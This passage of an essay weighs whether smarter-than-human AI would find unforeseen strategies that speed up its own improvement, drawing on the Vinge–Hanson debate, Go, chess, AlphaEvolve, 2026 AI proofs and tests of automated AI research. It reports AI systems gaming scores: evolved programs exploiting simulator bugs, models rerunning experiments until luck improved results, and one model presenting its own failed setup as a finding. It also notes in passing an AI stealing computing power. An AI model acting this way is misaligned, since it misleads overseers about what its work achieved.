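The same page describes a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimeter wide. He knew this estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares know of nobody else at the time who imagined such small memory devices, and they rightly call this a feat of prediction. Feynman showed that such density was possible, but progress towards it has been slow. More than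 sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card measures about 0.6 millimeters a side and holds one fifty-seventh as much as his cube would, so by these figures it is still about 6,000 times less dense.

In the past, millions of people found unforeseen solutions by running experiments over generations. That history is evidence that such solutions exist, but not that a single mind could find them quickly, although a smarter mind might need fewer steps. Even when the physics is known, new machines can take trial and error to develop, as *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues for machines built from molecules.

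### Limits that hold for any mind

Some things will stay impossible however clever the agent is. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nuclei. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so no mixture of ordinary chemicals will turn one into the other. Physicists eventually turned lead into gold with nuclear reactions. In 1900 it would have been wrong to predict that people would never make gold from lead, but right to predict that they would never do it by chemistry.

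A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post made the same point about physics in general, arguing that forecasters in 1900 would have got some of the limits right. He quoted the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who warned that any theory conflicting with the second law of thermodynamics had no hope. Under this law, heat does not flow from a cool room to a hot street by itself, so an air conditioner has to use energy to move it. For a room at 25°C and a street at 35°C, the law limits any machine to moving about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Ordinary air conditioners move three or four, so a superintelligence would have plenty of room for improvement without breaking the limit.

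Unknown facts can also rule solutions out, so not knowing them is a reason to be less sure both that a solution exists and that none does. Nielsen, a physicist who thought it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions were possible, gave two examples in 1998. Einstein's theory of relativity had made signals faster than light look impossible, because they could be used to send messages into the past. And in 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so the prohibition had gone unnoticed for half a century. Vinge, replying to Nielsen and other critics, agreed that such examples show some clear goals to be unattainable. Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, had argued in the same exchange that real processes always meet some resistance. Vinge answered that there may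 be obstacles we do not guess, and that some of the barriers we think immutable may be misconceptions.

The well-tested laws could themselves be wrong, as some have been before, but the corrections have mostly concerned extreme conditions. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics at very high speeds, and engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges. An unknown law would probably matter most where nobody has looked carefully, so it is less likely to matter in a chemistry laboratory than in the study of the brain.

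Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations if the galaxy has had time to produce many. This puzzle, the Fermi paradox, gets harder to explain the more one thinks advanced minds can do. If some undiscovered physics allowed travel at ten times the speed of light, visitors could have reached us from ten times as far away as at light speed in the same time, and so from a thousand times the volume of space. That nobody has come is weak evidence against such physics, since other civilizations may be very rare or may not last. Vinge thought that intelligence destroying itself would explain the silence better than intelligence growing beyond our understanding.

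### Chaos and steering

A different limit is that nobody can measure some systems accurately enough to predict them far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that even a mind whose intelligence, memory and computing power were limited only by the laws of physics would be poor at predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, halving the error in the first measurements adds two days of useful forecasts. Measurements a thousand times more accurate add about 20 days, and those a million times more accurate add about 40.

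The weather behaves much like this. Simulations of the atmosphere are reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Better measurements could extend the reliable period somewhat but could never remove the error completely, because quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics are often still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but we know roughly how often it rains in that month. In some systems the statistics also change chaotically, so they can't be predicted either.

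Heninger and Johnson's most interesting example is the brain, because the human mind is where Yudkowsky most expects magic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would react, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Heninger and Johnson say it is still an open question whether the whole brain is mostly chaotic. One reader objected that people manipulate one another all the time without being able to predict each other this well. This seems right, since a confidence trickster can deceive a victim without knowing exactly what the victim will think days later.

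Other readers replied that an agent can often steer a system that it cannot predict. People cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Chaos can even help, because a small push at the right moment can move the system a long way in the desired direction. To choose that push, the agent must know the system's state and laws well enough, and it has to keep measuring and correcting. If it loses contact with the system, the errors grow again and it loses control. A less intelligent rival can also cancel the pushes by reacting quickly. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, such as a single act today that produces a chosen election result in ten years, but not plans that the agent can adjust along the way.

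Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think that humans are close to them. His evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. The best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. An earlier study by Tetlock had found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had concluded from it that such forecasting was impossible. They may still be right about forecasts made decades ahead, but the tournament showed that forecasts made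 months ahead can clearly be more accurate than most forecasters' results suggested.

Physics sets an upper limit on what any mind can do, and Epoch AI proposes a way to estimate a lower limit. It imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, and estimates how long they would need to build some technology by methods we already understand. If the answer is a few years, a billion smarter AIs could do it at least as fast, and strategies we cannot foresee would shorten the time further. The method works only for technologies whose engineering we can already outline, so it would have helped Tsiolkovsky with rockets but been no use to the tenth-century builder.

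### Whether we could follow an explanation

The builder could have learned how an air conditioner works, but some people think that we couldn't understand a superintelligence's ideas even with a patient teacher. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that once machines are smarter than people, things become "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions. He compared us to goldfish, which live alongside people but have no idea what people are doing.

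Hanson objected in 1998 that intelligence is not a single scale on which each creature baffles those below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, in which they can state and combine an enormous range of ideas, and he saw little reason to think we could not understand a new concept of mind if someone explained it to us. Even quite stupid computer programs can understand most things if someone explains them in enough detail. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, and that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

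Vinge had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but whose vast unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He was willing to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, a message to the same discussion, Hanson (1998) found this hard to object to. He granted that there might be styles of thought radically different from ours and turned to timing, which he now considered the central question.

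Hanson's side of the argument about goldfish seems stronger. If he is right, we are like the Victorians, who could have learned about nanotechnology, rather than the wolf facing a gun. But this only slightly weakens step 2, because Hanson's point is about whether we can understand an idea once someone explains it, while a forecaster has to judge it before anyone has explained it. The tenth-century builder had general language and could have followed a course in thermodynamics, but he would still have rejected the blueprint. Learning also takes time, so people might be capable of understanding every one of an AI's discoveries and still fall behind if the discoveries came faster than anyone could teach them.

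## What AI systems have found that people did not expect

AI systems have surprised experts for decades, so we can compare the first two steps of the argument with real cases. For each case, it helps to ask whether the method was new to experts, because forecasters could have allowed for a known method. It also helps to ask whether experts could see afterwards why it worked. If they could, they were like the Victorians with nanotechnology, and if not, they were closer to the wolf facing a gun. A discovery bears directly on the speed of takeoff only if it made AI itself improve faster, and very few have.

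### Move 37

The most famous case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Several of its moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The best remembered is move 37, a stone placed five lines in from the edge. Players were conventionally taught that a stone there would give the opponent too much territory along the side. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played it. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would choose the move.

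AlphaGo could make this estimate because Google DeepMind had first trained it on thousands of games between experts, and only then on games against versions of itself. During a game it tries out many continuations. It decides which move to explore next by adding a bonus to each move's estimated value:

bonus ∝ (probability that a human would play the move) ÷ (1 + number of times the search has tried it)

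A move that one person in ten would play starts with a bonus a thousand times larger than that of move 37. But after the search has tried the popular move a thousand times, its bonus has shrunk to about the size of move 37's. From then on, the search favors the move with the higher estimated value. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to make up for such a low probability.

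This is a good example of step 1, since anyone predicting AlphaGo's play from human habits would have almost ruled the move out. Lee said it changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was merely a machine. But both players knew all the rules, and professionals who later studied the game came to regard the move as a good one. A strong enough person also sometimes plays a rare move, as Lee did two games later when he won with one that AlphaGo had also given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played by a human.

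### Evolved programs

Much less capable programs can be just as surprising. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes, scores each copy with a "fitness function" the researcher chose, and breeds from the best scorers. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of unexpected results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories.

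In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to get further. Researchers used a program called GenProg to repair faulty sorting software, and tested whether the numbers the software returned were in order. GenProg made the software return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In a 1997 student competition, played on an unlimited tic-tac-toe board where five in a row wins, one evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

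None of these programs was smarter than its programmer. Their results support Arbital's remark that a program can surprise us by searching possibilities we find hard to handle, even if it is worse than us overall. Most of them found a gap between what the researchers had asked for and what they wanted, rather than doing the intended task especially well. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

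One story, however, fits the definition of strong cognitive uncontainability almost exactly. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake planes as they landed on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software controls how hard two drums brake it. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the simulator to store. It rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot. An engineer who had heard only the plan, "brake as violently as possible," would have expected it to score terribly until he learned how the simulator stored numbers.

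So a wide enough search can find a strategy that depends on a fact the experts don't know, even without great intelligence, if the environment contains such facts. Feldt also worked out what had happened by checking the simulator.

We can't estimate from these stories how often such things happen, because researchers submitted them for being surprising, the organisers then chose the best, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it, so a reader may decide too quickly that Sims should have expected the falling creatures.

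### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can test whether experts can learn ideas from a stronger system. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in its network for ideas that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

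They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while looking at a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line it had considered and rejected. They then solved an optimisation problem of this form:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · (activations along the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations along the rejected line)

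Here *v* is the direction, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Keeping this sum small forces most components to zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the choice.

To check that each concept was new, the researchers then compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept the concept only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games alone. To check that it was useful, they tried teaching it to another AI agent that did not have it, and dropped it if the agent's choices did not improve. In a position that illustrates one of the remaining concepts, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep playing on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side.

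The grandmasters tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. Their comments suggested they understood and liked the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual human rules of thumb.

This supports Hanson, who had argued against Vinge that people could understand a new concept if someone explained it. But the study was small. Four people did better the second time, though some of the improvement could be from practice, and the score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not games won. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples, so anything in AlphaZero that is hard to teach would probably have been excluded before a grandmaster saw it. They also looked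 only for concepts that the network stores as simple directions. The study therefore shows that some superhuman chess knowledge can be taught, but not how much.

### AlphaEvolve

Unlike the discoveries in Go, chess and the evolved programs above, AlphaEvolve made AI improve faster, and the gain was measured. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. It combines digital evolution with large language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code.

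*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites parts of some of the better ones, whereas older methods made random changes. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new programs, and the next round starts from those with the highest scores.

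AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, though it needs more additions. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 in 2022, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

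The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, which takes six levels of blocks, the ratio is (48 ÷ 49)⁶, or about 0.88, so the new method needs 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. (In practice the extra additions can cancel much of this.)

The result was new to specialists, but they could easily check it, because multiplying out the algebra confirms that the 48 products give the right answer. The following month, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that needs no complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods through gradual numerical adjustment, a technique that researchers already used.

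AlphaEvolve's less famous work has saved Google computing resources. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists four areas in which the system has improved code or designs: scheduling in data centers, matrix multiplication routines, hardware circuits and code produced by compilers. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement gave figures for the first two. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines had been in use for over a year and recovered on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. A better way of splitting large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1 percent.

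By these figures, that routine accounts for only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. To halve the training time, Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1 percent, each taken from the time that remained. The improvements were also of a kind that engineers look for anyway. The scheduling rule is a short piece of code that people can read, which is one reason Google was willing to use it.

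AlphaEvolve is still a case of the recursion that Yudkowsky described in 2008, because it runs on Gemini and has made Gemini cheaper to train. Its developers called the gains moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

Other people have since built on AlphaEvolve or copied it. One group used it to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). Open-source imitations appeared within months. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces one of them and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Since outsiders could reproduce the method so soon after its announcement, experts do not find it incomprehensible.

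AlphaEvolve still needs people to specify what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months adjusting their problem descriptions and scoring rules before the system produced valid solutions. They recognized many of the constraints only when early results violated them, much as Sims learned that he had to rule out falling over. To find shortcuts to better AI without human help, AI will have to refine the problem descriptions and scoring rules itself.

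### The proofs of 2026

AI systems went much further in mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

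In November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with similar formulas. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but according to the theorem, no similarly short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

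*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in the same month a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2008, by the third day of its run. The conjecture is about formulas of low degree that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. It says that if the number varies a lot from one string to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit first, then look for the next influential one, and so keep up reasonably well with a quantum computer on most inputs.

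Experts had worked on these problems for between 18 and almost 50 years without finding a route that worked, so the proofs are strong evidence for step 1. They are weaker evidence that the ideas were foreign to mathematicians. A problem can stay open this long because the proof needs a concept that nobody has, or because it needs a long combination of known tools that nobody had the patience or luck to try.

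All three proofs have versions that a computer has checked using the proof-checking language Lean. The check establishes that every step follows, even if a reader doesn't understand why those steps were chosen. Human experts have also gone through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and understood it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named. This took them at most a few weeks.

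Mathematicians have been more explicit about novelty in another case, the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and the search concerns solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5). The tangent at that point meets the curve again where *x* is 129/100, which gives another solution, and this process can be continued forever. All the solutions come from one starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on.

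Elliptic curves of high rank are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 only in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* challenged AI to reach rank 30, in the hope that a solution would involve a useful new idea. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that this took days. The record has since reached 32.

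All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, not from a new idea, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The technique involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search" but pointed out that a human had constructed the crucial geometric object two decades earlier. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who has led much of the AI search, did find several other surfaces that work about as well. By his estimate, he and others have gone through about 10 billion billion curves, and three had rank 32 or more. Lewis Combes, whose team found one of the three, had half expected new records every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. Those records did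 not arrive, and he sees no hint of such a method.

This case suggests that a sudden gain is poor evidence of an unforeseen strategy, since much more effort on a known method can also produce a sudden gain. The record rose by one in the 18 years to 2024 and by three between August and November 2026, all with a method from 2006. The gain was also not hard to anticipate. In June, David Renshaw of Carnegie Mellon University had called the search "a juicy problem to throw computational resources at" when he set up a public leaderboard for it.

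### Research on AI itself

The argument depends on AI finding unforeseen improvements to AI, and its record of doing so is poor so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test. Researchers at Epoch AI picked a recent technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each. The task was to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. The researchers would then compare the new technique with SDPO.

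On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, and Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated how new their methods were.

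Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not fully match its results either. Owen and Bye take this to mean that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. The comparison has limits, though, because SDPO is one of the ideas that worked. Many human researchers given the same processor time and instructions would also have failed to match it, and the test included no such group. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better at the task than models from a year earlier would have.

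In a broader study, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

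*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in two agents in a separate trial. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach, although they finished with more than half their budget unspent. When reviews of their work identified problems, they added caveats and carried on.

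AI proved conjectures that had defeated experts for decades and, in the same year, did very badly at this, probably because the quality of the feedback differed. A proof checker rejects a wrong step immediately and with very little computation, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and keep only what is sound. A training experiment takes hours of processor time, and its result depends partly on luck. Fable 5 could therefore make a useless method look better by rerunning it, which would never have worked with a proof checker such as Lean.

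AI helps a great deal with AI research when the goal is easy to measure. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster. It randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Evaluators have also estimated that Anthropic's overall pace of improvement has about doubled. But making code run faster is a known mechanism of progress, so forecasters can account for it.

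### Who writes the test

Of these cases, only the aircraft simulator clearly involved a strategy that experts would have rejected if someone had described it to them beforehand, and that strategy depended on a programming error. The results in Go, chess and mathematics were surprising, but experts could recognise them as good and in several cases have learned from them. Only AlphaEvolve's discoveries at Google had a measured effect, of about 1 percent, on the cost of building AI.

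Stranger strategies would be scarce in this record even if AI could find them. In almost every case, people had supplied a test of success in advance, such as the rules of chess, a scoring program or a proof checker. The test let them accept a solution they had not thought promising and study it afterwards. A tenth-century builder with a thermometer would likewise have accepted a working air conditioner. Where no quick test exists, as with a new theory of how to train AI, people have to judge a proposal before they know whether it works. If a good proposal rested on facts they lacked, they might take it for another of the models' mistakes.

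## From unforeseen methods to faster and sudden gains

A smarter mind could use methods we did not foresee and still make slow progress. Step 3 of the argument is that its unforeseen strategies would speed up the improvement of AI, and part of step 4 is that the gains may come suddenly. In 1993 Vinge argued that smarter minds are unforeseeable and that they would bring very fast progress, but he did not derive the second claim from the first. Five years later, some of his readers asked whether it followed.

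### The 1998 debate on timing

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members wanted to use technology to transform human life.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, thought people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different claims, which he called verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence and unpredictability. He was not at all sure of the third, even if the first two were true. He thought it was a very strong claim, because it means we could never know much about the world after superintelligence, however hard we tried. Nobody would then have a reason to try to make things go well, since nobody could foresee the results of today's actions.

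Speed and unpredictability can certainly occur separately. An AI might improve computer chips very quickly using methods that every engineer recognises. Evolution turned single cells into elephants, which nobody watching the cells could have foreseen, but it took billions of years.

Hanson objected mainly to the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree it is hard to set limits on what our descendants will achieve if they survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology. But Vinge seemed to claim that changes on this scale would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson thought few people would endorse this, and he could not find an analysis that supported it.

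The two claims are easy to confuse because both start from something we can't rule out. If we can't name a feat that AI will never manage, we can't be certain that it won't manage a given feat next year, but that doesn't make it likely to. Similarly, not knowing the highest mountain a climber could get up doesn't tell us how fast she climbs. The claim that AI may eventually manage any given feat is much weaker than the claim that it will manage every feat by some early date.

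Vinge expected fast progress because machines could try things out in simulation far faster than people can in their heads. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. He also pointed out that when computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, progress hardly sped up at all.

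The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter. He thought the world's ability to solve problems might grow in proportion to computers' total power once that power was thousands or millions of times that of all human brains. Hanson answered that, at its current rate, computing power would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Neither man's reasoning depended on minds that we cannot understand.

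Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then be harder to understand than before. Neither claim was about speed, and he called very fast progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. On September 16, Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet. A very fast takeoff came first. The second most likely outcome was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. Hanson then gave up, because he had concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of his concept and that Vinge did not want to defend them.

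### Why extra routes should help

There is a better way to get from unforeseen strategies to speed. Suppose that an AI is trying to become ten times as capable and is free to use any route. If the known routes take times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and the routes that nobody has foreseen take times *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, then:

min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ) ≤ min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

Adding numbers to a list can lower its minimum but never raise it. In the airport story, the back road can't make the friend late, because he will ignore it if it is slow.

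Yudkowsky reasons similarly in "Returns on Unknown Unknowns", a section near the end of his argument for a fast takeoff in the 2013 report. He says that people today can do things that would have been magic in the eleventh century, although a thousand years is not very long, and that humans are incomprehensible to chimpanzees, although the two brains have similar designs. He concludes that more thinking time or a better brain design has a significant probability of delivering "damn near anything in terms of capability".

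He then argues that good and bad surprises would not cancel out. Unknown possibilities widen the range of outcomes in both directions, but an agent that can choose will take the good ones. The true laws of nature might allow investments worse than anyone has imagined, such as a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, but a superintelligence would not buy it.

An invented example illustrates how much time a choice of routes can save. A known route takes 24 months. A new route is equally likely to take 12 months or 36, so an AI that commits to it blindly will also need 24 months on average. An AI that can tell in advance how long the new route will take will use it only when it is shorter, which lowers the average to (12 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18 months. With three independent new routes of this kind, the chance that none is short is 1 in 8, and the average falls to 13.5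 months.

The AI saves time only if it can quickly tell good routes from bad ones. If it must spend six months finding out whether its one new route is short, it will finish after 18 months or 30, an average of 24, and so save no time on average. An AI that runs as many copies can have some of them test the new route while the rest continue along the known one. It then finishes after 18 months or 24, an average of 21. Epoch AI's experiments with automated research are relevant here because the models in them were bad at telling a useful training method from a lucky result.

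Yudkowsky concludes from these unknown possibilities that an intelligence explosion might go faster than he expects, that we can't reliably set limits on what a smarter agent can do, and that people will probably get only one chance to build such an agent well. He says he already believed these things for other reasons. He doesn't think we should be certain that a being slightly smarter than a human would take over the universe in five seconds, and he admits that he doesn't know what probability to give to less extreme feats.

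### Unforeseen obstacles

The inequality compares the times the routes actually take, but a forecaster has only estimates. Suppose the forecaster allows 24 months for the best known route, which will actually take 48. If the AI finds a shortcut that takes 30, it saves 18 months but still finishes six months later than forecast. So the inequality shows only that forecasts built from known mechanisms would be too slow if their estimates for the known routes were right.

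Yudkowsky's point about choice is also weaker against obstacles than against bad investments. An agent can decline to buy a contract, but choosing a different road to the airport won't help if all the roads cross the same broken bridge.

In 1998 Vinge suggested what such an obstacle might look like. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived. Their explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a law under which the best software people can build improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) If a machine a thousand times as powerful as some baseline has an effectiveness of 3, one a million times as powerful has an effectiveness of only 6. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He proposed watching whether engineers kept trying to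 specify large systems exactly, which would point towards the obstacle, or turned to less predictable, more biological methods, which would point towards a singularity. Engineers have since turned to the less predictable methods, and train today's AI models on examples instead of writing out rules for them.

Yudkowsky's report describes a similar possibility, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gains only log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain raises the total gain only to log(*w* + log(*w*)). With logarithms to base 10 and a million units of work, the first gain is 6, and reinvesting it adds less than 0.000003.

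His best answer to obstacles in general is that an intelligent agent responds to them. If you push a neutron-absorbing rod into a pile of uranium bricks, the bricks won't try to push it out. An AI that runs short of computing power might buy more, steal some, or rewrite its programs to need less. This is a good reason to expect smarter agents to get past more obstacles than we would, but doing so would still take time or resources.

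In an invented example, an AI project takes 24 months by known routes. There is a 30 percent chance that the AI finds a shortcut that cuts the time to 6 months. If it doesn't, there is a 40 percent chance that an unforeseen obstacle doubles the time to 48 months.

| What happens | Probability | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finds a shortcut | 0.30 | 6 |
| No shortcut and no obstacle | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 24 |
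| No shortcut, and an obstacle | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 48 |

The mean is 0.30 × 6 + 0.42 × 24 + 0.28 × 48 = 25.3 months, slightly later than the original forecast. The most likely outcome is still 24 months. But the chance of finishing within 6 months has risen from zero to 30 percent, and the chance of taking 48 months from zero to 28 percent. Anyone who needed a year to prepare would care much more about the 30 percent chance of finishing within 6 months than about the mean.

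Whether unknown factors bring the expected date forward depends on the balance between shortcuts and obstacles. With the same shortcut, the mean stays at 24 months if the chance of an obstacle is 32 percent. It drops to about 22 months if that chance is 20 percent, and rises to nearly 29 if it is 60 percent. The example also assumes that the shortcut avoids the obstacle. If the obstacle is just as likely to appear on the shortcut, and doubles the time it takes from 6 months to 12, the chance of finishing in 6 months falls to 18 percent.

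The result also depends on whether one averages times or speeds. A project that takes 24 months completes about 4.2 percent of the work each month. The average over the three outcomes in the table is 7.3 percent a month, so the expected pace is about 76 percent higher than the forecast, although the expected date is a little later. This happens because slow outcomes weigh most in an average of times and fast ones in an average of speeds. Someone who claims that forecasts tend to be too slow should therefore say whether this means the date or the pace.

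The argument gives forecasters a good reason to widen their range of estimates. To move the middle of that range, they would need some evidence that shortcuts are more common or more powerful than obstacles. A smarter mind's ability to choose well is only part of that evidence.

### Whether the easy wins run out

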